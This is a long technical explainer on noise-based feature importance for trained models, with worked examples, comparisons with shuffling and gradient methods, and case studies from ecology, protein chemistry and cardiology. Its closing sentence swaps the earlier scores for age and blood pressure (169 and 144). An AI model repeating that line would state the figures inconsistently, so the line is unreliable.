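# Ranking a Model's Inputs by Adding Noise: How the Method Works and How Its Results Are Checked

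## Background: trained models, their inputs and what it means to depend on one

Input-noise ranking estimates which inputs a trained machine-learning model depends on most. An analyst adds random noise to one input, leaves the others unchanged, and measures how much worse the model performs. After repeating this for each input, the analyst ranks the inputs by the drop in performance, largest first. The procedure does not require looking inside the model, so it works on both short formulas and large neural networks. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) described tests that add noise and measure the drop in accuracy as the ones practitioners most commonly used on deep networks.

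### A model with three inputs

The running example is an invented clinic that treats an illness partly caused by exposure to a solvent. For each patient, the clinic records age, blood pressure and weekly hours of exposure, and a doctor gives a severity score.

| Patient | Exposure | Age | Blood pressure | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 40 | 114 | 24 |
| B | 9 | 62 | 129 | 17 |
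| C | 13 | 50 | 127 | 27 |

The first three columns are *features*, the input variables of the model. Severity is the *target*, the quantity to predict. A *model* is a function that turns feature values into a prediction, and *training* means choosing the adjustable numbers in that function (its *weights*) so that the predictions fit rows whose targets the clinic already knows. In this clinic a point of severity raises blood pressure by one unit, and so does a year of age. Training therefore arrives at

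predicted severity = blood pressure − age − 50.

For patient B that gives 129 − 62 − 50 = 17, which is right. Exposure was also available, but training gave it a weight of zero because blood pressure and age together already determine the severity.

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a model's predictions are. The clinic uses mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses. A prediction of 20 for patient B would miss by 3 and add 9 to the squares being averaged. The loss should be computed on *held-out data*, rows that played no part in training, because a model tends to look better on the rows it was trained on than it really is, as SLDS-LMU's *PFI* explains. Held-out performance should also be checked before ranking any features, because a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one, as *Permutation feature importance*, a manual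 page of the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns.

The *standard deviation* of a column is the square root of the average squared distance from the column's mean, which is roughly a value's typical distance from the mean. Here it is 3 hours for exposure, 12 years for age, 13 units for blood pressure and 5 points for severity. *Gaussian noise* consists of random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. About two thirds of the draws fall within one standard deviation of zero. *Advantages of Synthetic Noise and Machine Learning for Analyzing Radioecological Data Sets* writes the operation as X + ν × SN, where X is the original value, SN is a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and ν is the size of the noise. The analyst would set ν to 12 years to add one standard deviation of noise to the ages.

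The idea behind the method is that if adding noise to a feature worsens the model's performance, the model was using that feature. Suppose the noise added to the ages of A, B and C is +9, −15 and +6 years. The predictions become 15, 32 and 21, the squared errors are 81, 225 and 36, and the loss rises from 0 to 114. Over many patients, the loss would settle at 144, the square of the noise's standard deviation of 12 years. Noise of one standard deviation in blood pressure raises the loss by 169, and noise in exposure doesn't change it. The ranking is therefore blood pressure, age, exposure.

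### Use, information and cause

A clinician who reads that ranking may take it to show which features the model uses, which carry information about the target, or which cause the target. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes these readings by defining when a feature is *irrelevant* in each sense. A feature is irrelevant to the model's function if some other function without that feature gives the same output everywhere. It carries no information about the target if the two are statistically independent. It has no causal relevance if intervening to change its value leaves the distribution of the target unchanged.

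In the clinic, the three answers differ. Each hour of exposure adds a point of severity, and unrelated causes account for the rest. Severity then raises blood pressure, and age raises it independently.

| Feature | Rise in loss under noise | Correlation with severity | Causes severity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure | 169 | 0.38 | No, it is an effect |
| Age | 144 | 0 | No |
| Exposure | 0 | 0.60 | Yes |

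Exposure is the only cause and the most informative single column, but it comes last in the noise ranking. The ranking is still correct, because this model would predict just as well without that column.

Age alone does not predict illness, because old and young patients are equally ill on average. But blood pressure without age predicts illness poorly. The best straight-line prediction from blood pressure has a loss of 21.3, against 25 for always guessing the average. Adding age reduces the loss to zero, because the model can subtract the part of blood pressure that comes from getting older. Statisticians call a feature like age a *suppressor variable*. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example with two features. One is signal plus disturbance, the other is the disturbance alone, and weights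 of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly. The blood-pressure example comes from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024).

To say that a feature "carries information", we need to specify whether it does so alone or in combination with the other features. Raskutti and colleagues separate the two, and their simplest illustration uses two coin flips and a target that records whether they differ. One flip alone gives no information about the target, but both together determine it.

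Researchers disagree about whether a method that gives age a high score has made a mistake. Under the definition Wilming and colleagues use, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so age should score zero. They show algebraically that permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the examples, fails this standard, as do most of the other methods they study. Haufe and colleagues go further and doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion at all. Their doubt is reasonable, since the clinic model's predictions are uncorrelated with age even though age appears in its formula.

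The way out, I would suggest to any reader of such a table, is to ask what exactly has changed.

 

When a patient ages ten years, blood pressure also rises by ten units, and the prediction doesn't change. But if a clerk enters an age that is wrong by ten years, blood pressure stays the same and the prediction is off by ten points. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) formalizes this distinction by separating the real-world variable from the model's input, so that intervening on a feature means changing only the number that goes into the model. Adding noise is like repeating the clerk's error at random. Under that reading, a high score for age is correct, and Haufe's objection limits what we can conclude from it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reach a similar position about a different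 family of scores. They argue that whether scores should be true to the model or to the data depends on the application, and their cases include credit scoring and biological discovery.

The most tempting and least safe way to interpret a model's dependence on an input is as a causal effect. A drug that lowers blood pressure would lower the severity predicted by the clinic's model without changing the illness. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that a positive importance score does not show whether a variable is a cause of the target, an effect of it, or neither. Parr (2020) says in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* that this confusion is common in practice, and it also occurs with noise tests. *The role of artificial intelligence in developing a banking risk index* adds noise to financial ratios, records how the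 model's output changes, and calls the result "causal importance".

### Whole datasets and single patients, loss and output

A noise ranking describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while an *attribution* describes one prediction, so the two can differ without contradicting each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. For the clinic's formula, a simple split compares each patient with the average one, who is 50 years old with a blood pressure of 120 and a severity of 20. Patient A is ten years younger, which adds 10 points, and has a blood pressure six units lower, which subtracts 6, giving a severity of 24. Age therefore matters more than blood pressure for A. Patient C is 50, so age contributes nothing and blood pressure contributes all 7 points of difference from the average.

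The choice of what to measure when the input changes also matters. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sorted 26 explanation methods partly by this choice. Some methods track the model's output for one input, some the loss for one input, and some the loss over a dataset. A fourth patient is aged 50 and has a true severity of 20, but nervousness has raised the blood pressure reading to 126. The model predicts 26, a squared error of 36. If a draw of noise adds six years to the recorded age, the prediction drops to 20. The output has changed by six points, but the loss has fallen to zero, so a change in output can make a prediction more accurate. Over many draws, this patient's loss would still rise.

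Noise can greatly change the output of a classifier, a model that chooses among categories, without changing its accuracy. If noise lowers the model's confidence in the right category from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still chooses that category, so its accuracy stays the same. Measuring loss requires known targets, and mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* recommends independent test data for methods that depend on performance; for methods that use only predictions, the choice between training and test data matters less. In the following chapters, the noise score is a change in loss or accuracy, averaged over a dataset.

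### SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad

Two well-known techniques also add Gaussian noise and have names easily confused with this method's. Both start from a *gradient*, the rate at which the model's output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. For an image classifier, the gradient gives one number per pixel, and a picture of those numbers is often speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the speckle came from meaningless small-scale fluctuations in the gradient, so they made many noisy copies of one image, computed the gradient for each copy, and averaged the results. On the image classifier they tested, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking pictures, and using more than about 50 copies made little further difference.

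SmoothGrad does not measure lost performance, and it adds noise to all the pixels at once. In the clinic model, the gradient is 1 for blood pressure, −1 for age and 0 for exposure, whatever the patient's values, so SmoothGrad returns those three numbers at any noise level. The noise score for age, by contrast, is 144 at one standard deviation and 576 at two. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) also states that SmoothGrad does not change the underlying attribution method and so inherits its weaknesses.

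*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) applies noise to a model's weights instead of its inputs. It multiplies each weight by a random number centred on 1, computes an explanation from each altered model, and averages the explanations. It uses the fall in accuracy only to set the amount of noise, and recommends enough to remove about 5 per cent of the model's advantage over chance. For example, a ten-category classifier with 90 per cent accuracy, where chance is 10 per cent, would fall to 86 per cent. The fall in accuracy is a measure of the whole model, so it does not rank individual features.

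### Why a ranking needs checking

Anyone can read the clinic model's formula and see that the ranking is right. A network with millions of weights has no formula that can be read this way, and as Yang (2019) notes in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, nobody knows which input features are in fact important to the model. A forecast of severity can be scored against the severity the doctor later records, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that no such record exists for an explanation. Smilkov's group had to judge their maps largely by eye, asking whether the highlights fell on the object in the picture. This tests agreement with human expectations, and a map could do well on it by hiding a model's faults.

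Explanation methods often disagree about the same model, and researchers have proposed more and more ways to evaluate these methods without agreeing on a standard. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics.

A noise score measures how much the loss rises when noise is added to a feature. People want to use it as evidence that the model's ordinary performance depends on that feature, but this inference can fail. The loss might rise, for instance, because the noised inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The score therefore needs to be checked, even when it measures the rise in loss correctly. Haufe and colleagues object to treating an algorithm's output as the definition of what the algorithm was meant to find.

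A check also has to compare the ranking with the right ground truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour, and the two can conflict. A doctor who knows that the solvent causes the illness and expects exposure to top the list would reject a ranking that is correct for this model.

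## How the noise test works and what its score measures

In full, the noise test has five steps:

1. Run the trained model on held-out rows with known targets and record the average loss. This is the baseline.
2. Choose one feature and add Gaussian noise at the chosen level to its value in every row, with a separate draw for each row.
3. Run the same model on the altered rows and record the new average loss.
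4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh draws, average the new losses and subtract the baseline. The difference is the feature's noise score.
5. Restore the column and move to the next feature. When every feature has a score, sort them, largest first.

The model never changes, so the cost is only that of running it. Twenty features with 30 draws each take 601 passes through the data, counting the baseline. In symbols, the score of feature j is

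S_j = E[L(f(x + σ_j ε e_j), y)] − E[L(f(x), y)].

Here x is a row of feature values, y its target, f the model and L the loss. The random draw ε has a standard deviation of 1, and σ_j scales it to the noise level for feature j. The vector e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so only feature j receives noise. E is the average over rows and, in the first term, also over draws of ε.

The test adds noise to the inputs of a model that has already been trained. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) contrasts this with an older practice of adding noise during training to improve the network. The paper gives the mean squared error with noise for a network with one input feature. The noise score is that error minus the error without noise.

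The other features keep the values they have in each row. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes the test as holding the other inputs "at a constant value", which, taken literally, is a different test. Suppose a model multiplies two features, f = x1 × x2, and both have a mean of zero. If x2 is fixed at its mean, the output is always zero, so x1 would score zero even though the model uses both features.

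### A linear model worked by hand

In this example, the model is f = 2x1 + x2 and the target equals f exactly, so the baseline loss is zero. The features are independent and standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To show the arithmetic, the example uses only four rows and two sets of noise draws at σ = 1.

| Row | x1 | x2 | Target | First draw | Second draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
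| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Adding the first draw to x1 in row 1 changes the prediction to 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4, an error of 1. Over the four rows, the squared errors are 1, 5.76, 0.36 and 4.84, which average 2.99. The second set of draws gives an average of 5.20, and the mean of the two averages is the estimated score, about 4.1. Adding the same draws to x2 gives averages of 0.75 and 1.30, for a score of about 1.0.

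The exact values are 4 and 1. Noise in x1 moves the prediction by 2σε, so the squared error is 4σ²ε². The average of ε² is 1, so the average squared error is 4σ². The same steps give σ² for x2. In general, a feature with weight w in a linear model has a noise score of w²σ² under squared error.

Shuffling x1 gives each row another row's value, so the prediction is off by twice the difference between two independent values. That difference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the score for x1 is 4 × 2 = 8. The score for x2 is 2. If the analyst instead sets x1 to its mean of zero in every row, the error is 2x1, and the score is its average square, 4. Doing the same to x2 gives a score of 1. Replacing the column with fresh noise of standard deviation 1 gives the same scores as shuffling.

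| Operation | Correlation of new value with old | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add noise, σ = 1 | 0.71 | 4 | 1 |
| Replace with noise | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Shuffle | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Set to the mean | none, the column is constant | 4 | 1 |

All four operations rank x1 first by the same ratio, but their scores don't measure the same loss of information. Setting x1 to its mean removes all the information in the column, and the score of 4 is exactly how much a model's error must rise when it predicts without x1. Shuffling removes just as much information, but the model still multiplies the wrong values by 2, which adds another 4 to the error. Additive noise at σ = 1 leaves half of the column's variance recoverable (0.71 squared is 0.5). A model trained on the noised column would lower its weight on x1 from 2 to 1, and its error would rise by only 2. The other 2 points of the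 noise score arise because the tested model keeps the weight of 2 that it learned from clean values.

### When the operations disagree

In a curved model, the three operations can rank the features differently. Suppose the model and the target are both x1² + 2x2, and the features are standard normal. Adding noise with σ = 1 to x1 changes x1² by 2x1ε + ε², and the average square of that change is 4 + 3 = 7. Shuffling x1 scores 4, and setting it to its mean scores 3. For x2, noise scores 4, shuffling scores 8, and setting it to its mean scores 4. Additive noise therefore ranks x1 first, while the other two operations rank x2 first. Noise widens the spread of the x1 column, and squaring magnifies the large values, whereas shuffling doesn't change the spread. The choice of σ matters here too, since it determines how much the column spreads.

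The scores differ more when training gives a feature a weight it shouldn't have. Suppose x1 has nothing to do with the target, but training on too few rows gave it a weight of 2. The baseline loss is then 4. Shuffling leaves the loss at 4, because another patient's irrelevant value adds no more error than the right patient's did, so the score is zero. Setting x1 to its mean removes all the error, for a score of −4. The noise score is still 4, because for a linear model under squared error it depends on the model's weights and not on the targets. A high noise score shows that the model responds strongly to the feature, but not whether that response improves its predictions, so it is worth also shuffling the column or setting it to its mean.

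In *Feature Importance in Supervised Training*, Heaton (2018) set two aims for any such disturbance: it should leave the feature with little or no predictive power, and it should not otherwise harm the model. Heaton recommends shuffling because it gives each target the wrong feature value while keeping the column's distribution. Additive noise at σ = 1 meets neither aim, because the original values still account for half the column's variance and the noise widens the distribution. Much stronger noise meets the first aim but falls further short of the second.

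Heaton also divides each score by the largest, which turns all four rows of the table above into 1 and 0.25. But his sample table divides the loss after the disturbance rather than the rise in loss. Its least important feature has a loss of 0.5 and an importance of 0.1. If the baseline loss were also 0.5, that feature's true score would be zero.

### Origins in ecology and in random forests

Ecologists adopted the noise test for small neural networks around the end of the 1990s. Scardi and Harding trained networks with 3 and 12 inputs on data from Chesapeake Bay in *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production* (1999), and later users credit them with the method. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek called it "Perturb" in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003) and compared it with six other methods on a network that predicted the density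 of brown trout nests from habitat features. They found that Perturb ordered the inputs well but was unstable, and they preferred a gradient-based method. Olden, Joy and Death responded in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (2004) by comparing methods on simulated data, where the right order is known.

The ecologists set the size of the noise relative to each feature's range. In *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy*, Franceschini, Gandola and colleagues (2018) rescaled their inputs to run from 0 to 1 and added noise between −0.3 and 0.3. In *An ecologically constrained procedure for sensitivity analysis of Artificial Neural Networks*, Franceschini, Tancioni and colleagues (2019) widened this to between −0.5 and 0.5 for a network that predicted the number of fish species at Italian river sites from 27 variables. Adding noise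 to the river's slope raised the mean squared error by 101.1 per cent, and adding it to pH raised the error by 57.8 per cent.

Shuffling has a separate origin, Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the rows, which leaves some rows out. Breiman shuffled one variable among the left-out rows, ran them through the tree, and compared the forest's errors with and without the shuffling. He needed no separate test set because the tree had not been trained on those rows. He described the shuffled variable as "noised up", and work on shuffling and work on adding noise have shared vocabulary since.

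In one example, he used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict each member's party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A new forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3 per cent, about the same as with all 16. In his diabetes data, variable 8 had the second-highest score, but adding it to a forest that already had variable 2 lowered the error only from 29.7 to 29.4 per cent, because the two variables contain some of the same information. Researchers still use the shuffling test, now usually called permutation importance. For example, *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) applies it to a problem from pure mathematics.

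### A protein network under full-range noise

Many protein structures in public databases contain metal atoms, some of which are contamination from the laboratory. Laveglia, Giachetti and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise the contaminants in *Learning to Identify Physiological and Adventitious Metal-Binding Sites*, using 1,944 zinc sites with a biological role and 3,352 without one. The network takes 29 features for each amino acid in the protein chain. Twenty record how often each kind of amino acid occurs at that position in related proteins, which biologists call conservation. Two measure exposure to water. The rest describe the local fold of the chain and the *binding role*, which is whether the amino acid touches the metal, lies close to it or does neither.

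The group used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the sites into ten parts, trained the model on eight, tuned it on one and tested it on the other, then rotated the parts until each had been the test set. Average test accuracy was 89.9 per cent.

They then added noise to the test sets, one feature at a time. For each value of feature i along the chain, they drew a new random number from a bell curve, multiplied it by α_i, the feature's full range, and added the result to the value. The feature's score was the accuracy before the noise minus the accuracy after it, averaged over the ten test sets. The binding-role columns shared one score, and the local-fold columns shared another.

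Binding role had the largest effect, followed closely by conservation of cysteine and of histidine, which were almost equal. Water exposure had a smaller but still substantial effect, and the local fold had almost none. Conservation of asparagine had some effect, which the group found hard to explain. Aspartate and glutamate had little effect, although other programs that predict metal sites use them extensively.

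Laveglia's group also trained new networks on subsets of the features. The four amino acids in this table are cysteine, histidine, asparagine and threonine.

| Features used in training | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| All 29 | 89.9 |
| Binding role and conservation of four amino acids | 86.6 |
| Binding role | 84.5 |
| Binding role and water exposure | 84.2 |
| Conservation of four amino acids | 80.9 |
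| Conservation of four amino acids and water exposure | 75.7 |
| Water exposure | 64.0 |

These results support the top of the noise ranking but cast doubt on water exposure's place in it. Always guessing "contaminant" would be right for 63.3 per cent of the sites, so a network given only water exposure learned almost nothing. Adding water exposure to the four amino acids lowered accuracy by five points, which is a weakness in the table because extra information shouldn't hurt a well-trained model. The group didn't search for the best network design for each subset, and they treat the figures as lower limits.

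Noise as wide as a feature's range is also stronger for some features than others, relative to their standard deviations. If a feature's values are spread evenly over its range, the standard deviation is 0.29 of the range, and full-range noise amounts to σ = 3.5. A column that marks 4 metal-binding amino acids in a chain of 300 with a 1 and the others with a 0 has a standard deviation of 0.11, so the same noise amounts to nearly σ = 9. This stronger noise may account for part of binding role's lead, though the 84.5 per cent it reaches alone is good evidence that it belongs near the top.

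### Sampling error

A noise score is an average over random draws, so a second run gives a different number. In the four-row example, the first set of draws gave x1 a score of 2.99 and the next gave 5.20. Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* shows how to put a confidence interval around such an average. Its method replaces a feature with values drawn at random from the feature's own column, but the same calculation works for added noise. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the per-row changes in loss, divided by the square root of the number of rows. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

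For x1 in the linear model, the change in loss in a single row is 4ε², which has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 5.7. With 100 rows, the standard error is 0.57 and the interval runs from about 2.9 to 5.1. The interval for x2 runs from 0.7 to 1.3, so the two don't overlap and 100 rows are enough to rank x1 above x2. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many rows. Even more rows are necessary when a model fits badly, because the noise also interacts with the model's existing errors, which adds variation without changing the average.

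Adding separate noise to each feature can reverse the ranking of two features with close scores. If the weights were 2 and 1.9, the true scores would be 4 and 3.61, and with 100 rows the ranking would be reversed about 30 per cent of the time. Using the same draws for both features prevents this. Every row then contributes 4ε² to one score and 3.61ε² to the other, so the feature with the larger weight scores higher on any set of draws. The gain is smaller in models that aren't linear, but reusing draws takes no extra computation, and it helps equally when comparing two models or two noise levels.

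Published tables often give the spread between repeats, which readers can mistake for the standard error. An example in the scikit-learn manual shuffles each feature of a diabetes dataset 30 times, for a model whose R² (the share of the target's variance it explains) is 0.356. One of the blood measurements scores 0.204 ± 0.050 and body mass index scores 0.176 ± 0.048. Those margins are standard deviations across single shuffles, so shuffling each column only once would put the two features in the wrong order about a third of the time. The standard error of each 30-shuffle average is only about 0.009, so the gap of 0.028 between the averages is a little over twice its own standard error.

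Merrick separates the uncertainty that comes from the random draws, with the data fixed, from the uncertainty about the wider population. More draws reduce only the first kind, because they add no patients to the held-out set. If noise in a feature raises the loss by 40 for one patient in ten and by nothing for the rest, the true score is 4. But a sample of 100 patients will often contain 7 or 13 of those affected instead of 10, so the interval stays at about 4 ± 2.4 however many draws the analyst makes. Merrick's interval for the population counts every draw on every row as a separate observation, which makes it too narrow when the same few rows recur many times. Averaging the draws within each row before measuring the spread between rows avoids this problem.

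### One fixed permutation

*One Permutation Is All You Need* (Dorador, 2025) proposes replacing the random shuffle with a fixed rearrangement. The analyst sorts the feature's values and moves each one halfway along the sorted list, wrapping round at the end. Every row then receives a value half the list away from its own in rank, which is the largest distance that all rows can share. In the linear model with evenly spread features, this gives scores of 12 and 3 under squared error, compared with 8 and 2 for random shuffling. Both scores rise by half, so the ranking stays the same.

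A fixed permutation gives the same score on every run with the same data, but that score can be consistently wrong. Averaging the scores from B random shuffles leaves a variance of v/B, where v is the variance between single shuffles. Dorador proves that the fixed permutation is more accurate when its squared error is smaller than the squared bias of random shuffling plus v/B. Because v/B approaches zero as B grows, the case for a fixed permutation is strongest when the analyst can run only a few shuffles.

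Dorador tested the proposal in 192 simulated scenarios, using linear and logistic models because the correct scores can be read from them. In linear regression, the fixed permutation's scores had an average correlation of 0.953 with the correct scores, compared with 0.910 for ten random shuffles, and took about a quarter of the time to compute. In classification with a linear rule, the average correlations were 0.962 and 0.882.

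The randomness of shuffling probably explains little of that gap. Using ten shuffles instead of one divides the variance by ten, yet in linear regression it raised the correlation only from 0.900 to 0.910. Dorador's method also measures the change in the model's predictions instead of the rise in loss. This score depends only on how the model responds, so it should follow the model's weights more closely than a score that also involves noisy targets. It would likewise be high for the worthless x1, which has a weight of 2, while shuffling x1 and measuring the loss gives zero.

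## How much noise to add

Gaussian noise, unlike a fixed permutation, requires choosing a strength, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. With weak noise, the score measures how steeply the model's output changes around the feature's existing values. Strong noise destroys the feature's information, so the score depends on how badly the model does without it. A feature can matter a lot by one measure and little by the other.

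### A ranking that reverses

Suppose the model is f = x1 + 0.3 sin(20 x2), the target equals f, and the features x1 and x2 are independent and standard normal. The sine term adds at most 0.3 to the output, but it completes a full cycle every 0.31 units of x2.

Noise in x1 moves the prediction by σε, so the score of x1 is σ². Noise in x2 shifts the angle of the sine by 20σε. The squared change in the sine, averaged over all starting angles, is 1 − cos(20σε). Averaging over the noise draws gives 1 − exp(−200σ²), and multiplying by 0.3² gives x2 a score of 0.09(1 − exp(−200σ²)).

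| σ | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | x2, by 18 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.078 | x2, by 8 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | neither |
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | x1, by 11 to 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.09 | x1, by 100 to 1 |

All of these rows are correct. An engineer who wants to know which sensor needs to be more precise should use the top of the table, because a tiny error in x2 does more harm than one of the same size in x1. Someone deciding which sensor the model could do without should look further down, though shuffling is a cleaner test for this and gives scores of 2 and 0.09.

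### Small noise measures slopes

For small σ there is a general formula. Write δ = σε for the shift in feature j, and f′ and f″ for the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to that feature. The output after the shift is approximately f + δf′ + ½δ²f″. Subtracting the target y, squaring, and dropping everything smaller than δ² leaves

(f − y)² + 2δ(f − y)f′ + δ²[f′² + (f − y)f″].

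The leading term is the baseline loss. The average of δ is zero, so the middle term disappears, and the average of δ² is σ². The noise score is therefore

S_j ≈ σ² E[(∂f/∂x_j)² − (y − f) ∂²f/∂x_j²].

Bishop (1995) derived this expansion in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* to explain why adding noise during training makes networks smoother. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) restated it in *Staying on the Manifold*. Both papers mistakenly include an extra factor of ½ in the second-derivative term, as a simple example shows. For f = x² at x = 1, with a target of 0 and σ = 0.1, the exact rise in squared error is 0.0603. The formula above gives 0.06, and the papers' version gives 0.05.

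The second-derivative term is zero for a linear model, so a linear model's noise scores depend only on its weights. For curved models, Bishop shows that the term averages to zero when the model predicts the average target for each input, even if individual targets are far from the prediction. If the model is biased, the term can make a score negative. For example, at a peak where the prediction is too high, f′ is zero and noise lowers the prediction towards the target, so the loss falls.

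For a well-fitted model, the score is then σ² times the average squared slope. In the sine example, the slope is 1 for x1 and 6 cos(20 x2) for x2. The square of the x2 slope averages 18, which explains the 18-to-1 lead. The approximation holds only while the noise is small compared with the ripple. At σ = 1, it gives x2 a score of 18 instead of 0.09.

Bishop also covers log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a classifier gave to the correct category. If p is the predicted probability and the model's probabilities are correct on average, the score is about ½σ² times the average of (∂p/∂x_j)²/(p(1 − p)). In logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, this reduces to ½σ²w_j² times the average of p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a patient at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 for a patient at p = 0.99, borderline patients count about 25 times as much as near-certain ones.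 All the features share this factor, so it doesn't affect their order within one such model. However, it makes a model with predictions near 0 or 1 look less dependent on every feature than a model with predictions near 0.5.

Engineers who study computer simulations use the average squared slope as an importance measure. In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) relate it to the effect of redrawing a feature at random. For an independent, standard normal feature, half the average squared change in output after a redraw is at most the average squared slope. The two are equal in a linear model. For x2 in the sine model, they are 0.045 and 18, so the upper limit holds but is 400 times the actual value, which is too high to be informative.

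This makes small noise more useful for ruling out unimportant features than for ranking features. If a feature's average squared slope is close to zero, redrawing it can't change the output much, but a larger slope doesn't reliably mean a larger effect. For an artificial function with 20 inputs, Lamboni and colleagues found that the average squared slope of the third input was 14 times that of the ninth. Yet redrawing the ninth had the larger effect, with 19.2% of the output's variance depending on it, alone or in combination with other inputs, compared with 16.5% for the third.

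### A heart disease study with noise of 0.001

Kim and Kang (2017), in *Neural Network-Based Coronary Heart Disease Risk Prediction Using Feature Correlation Analysis*, ranked features by adding noise of at most 0.001. Their data covered 4,146 people from a Korean national health survey. The 1,115 people at high risk had at least one of five conditions, such as hypertension or angina. The network had 16 inputs and four hidden units. For each feature, they added the noise and averaged the change in the network's output, then sorted the features by this average. Total cholesterol came first with 0.100, followed by age (0.081), systolic blood pressure (0.073) and diastolic blood pressure (0.049).

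They then removed the lowest-ranked feature, retrained the network, and repeated this until performance fell. The best network left out seven features: sex, haemoglobin, thyroid disease, chronic renal failure, hepatitis B, hepatitis C and cirrhosis. It was 81.2 per cent accurate, compared with 73.1 per cent for always guessing "low risk" for these people.

Noise this small tests the slope of the network's output near the recorded values. If the inputs ran from 0 to 1, 0.001 would be about three weeks of age or half a unit of cholesterol. For hepatitis C, recorded as yes or no, it would be a thousandth of the difference between "no" and "yes". The slope at "no" needn't resemble the effect of switching to "yes", because a network's output can be flat near 0 and steep further on. Kim and Kang also measured the change in output rather than in loss, so their measure includes responses that don't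 improve the prediction.

The retraining is better evidence, but it couldn't have exposed many mistakes at the bottom of the list. Only three people had hepatitis C, ten had cirrhosis and twelve had renal failure. Even with thyroid disease and hepatitis B included, these five conditions affect at most 127 people, or 3 per cent of the data. Removing all five columns could leave a network's accuracy almost unchanged, however much they matter for those people.

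### Large noise and saturation

With σ = 3, the original values account for a tenth of the variance of the noised column, and with σ = 10, a hundredth. Adding more noise removes little further information but still affects the score. Under squared error, the score of a linear feature grows with σ² without limit. A score based on accuracy is limited, because accuracy can't fall much below chance.

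Take the classifier sign(2x1 + x2), which answers "positive" or "negative", with independent standard normal features and targets that it gets right every time. The noise changes the answer when it pushes the sum across zero. The sums before and after the noise are two correlated normal variables, and the probability that their signs differ is

error = arctan(w_j σ/‖w‖)/π,

where w_j is the feature's weight and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, here √5.

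| Operation | Error for x1 (%) | Error for x2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 23 | 13 |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 46 | 43 |
| Noise, σ = 100 | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| Shuffle | 44 | 20 |

Shuffling the x2 column leaves the classifier 80 per cent accurate because x1 still contributes most of the sum, so x2 is neither essential nor as important as x1. At σ = 100, however, both features look essential and equally important. Noise that large in x2 also swamps x1, so the model's accuracy falls to chance even though x1 is intact.

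The order is still correct at σ = 100, but detecting a gap of 0.36 percentage points with separate draws for each feature would take about 150,000 rows. At σ = 1, about 120 rows are enough. Very small noise is also a poor choice, because at σ = 0.01 a test on 1,000 rows would produce only about three errors for x1 and one or two for x2. Log loss would be more useful with such small noise, since it also reflects changes in confidence that don't change the answer.

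### Scaling the noise to each feature

Adding noise of the same raw size to every column makes the ranking depend on the units. In the clinic model, noise with a standard deviation of 10 would give age and blood pressure a score of 100 each. If the clinic recorded age in months, the trained model's weight on age would be one-twelfth as large, and noise of 10 months would give age a score of only 0.7. Setting σ as a multiple of each feature's standard deviation removes this problem, and age and blood pressure then score 169 and 144 whatever the units.

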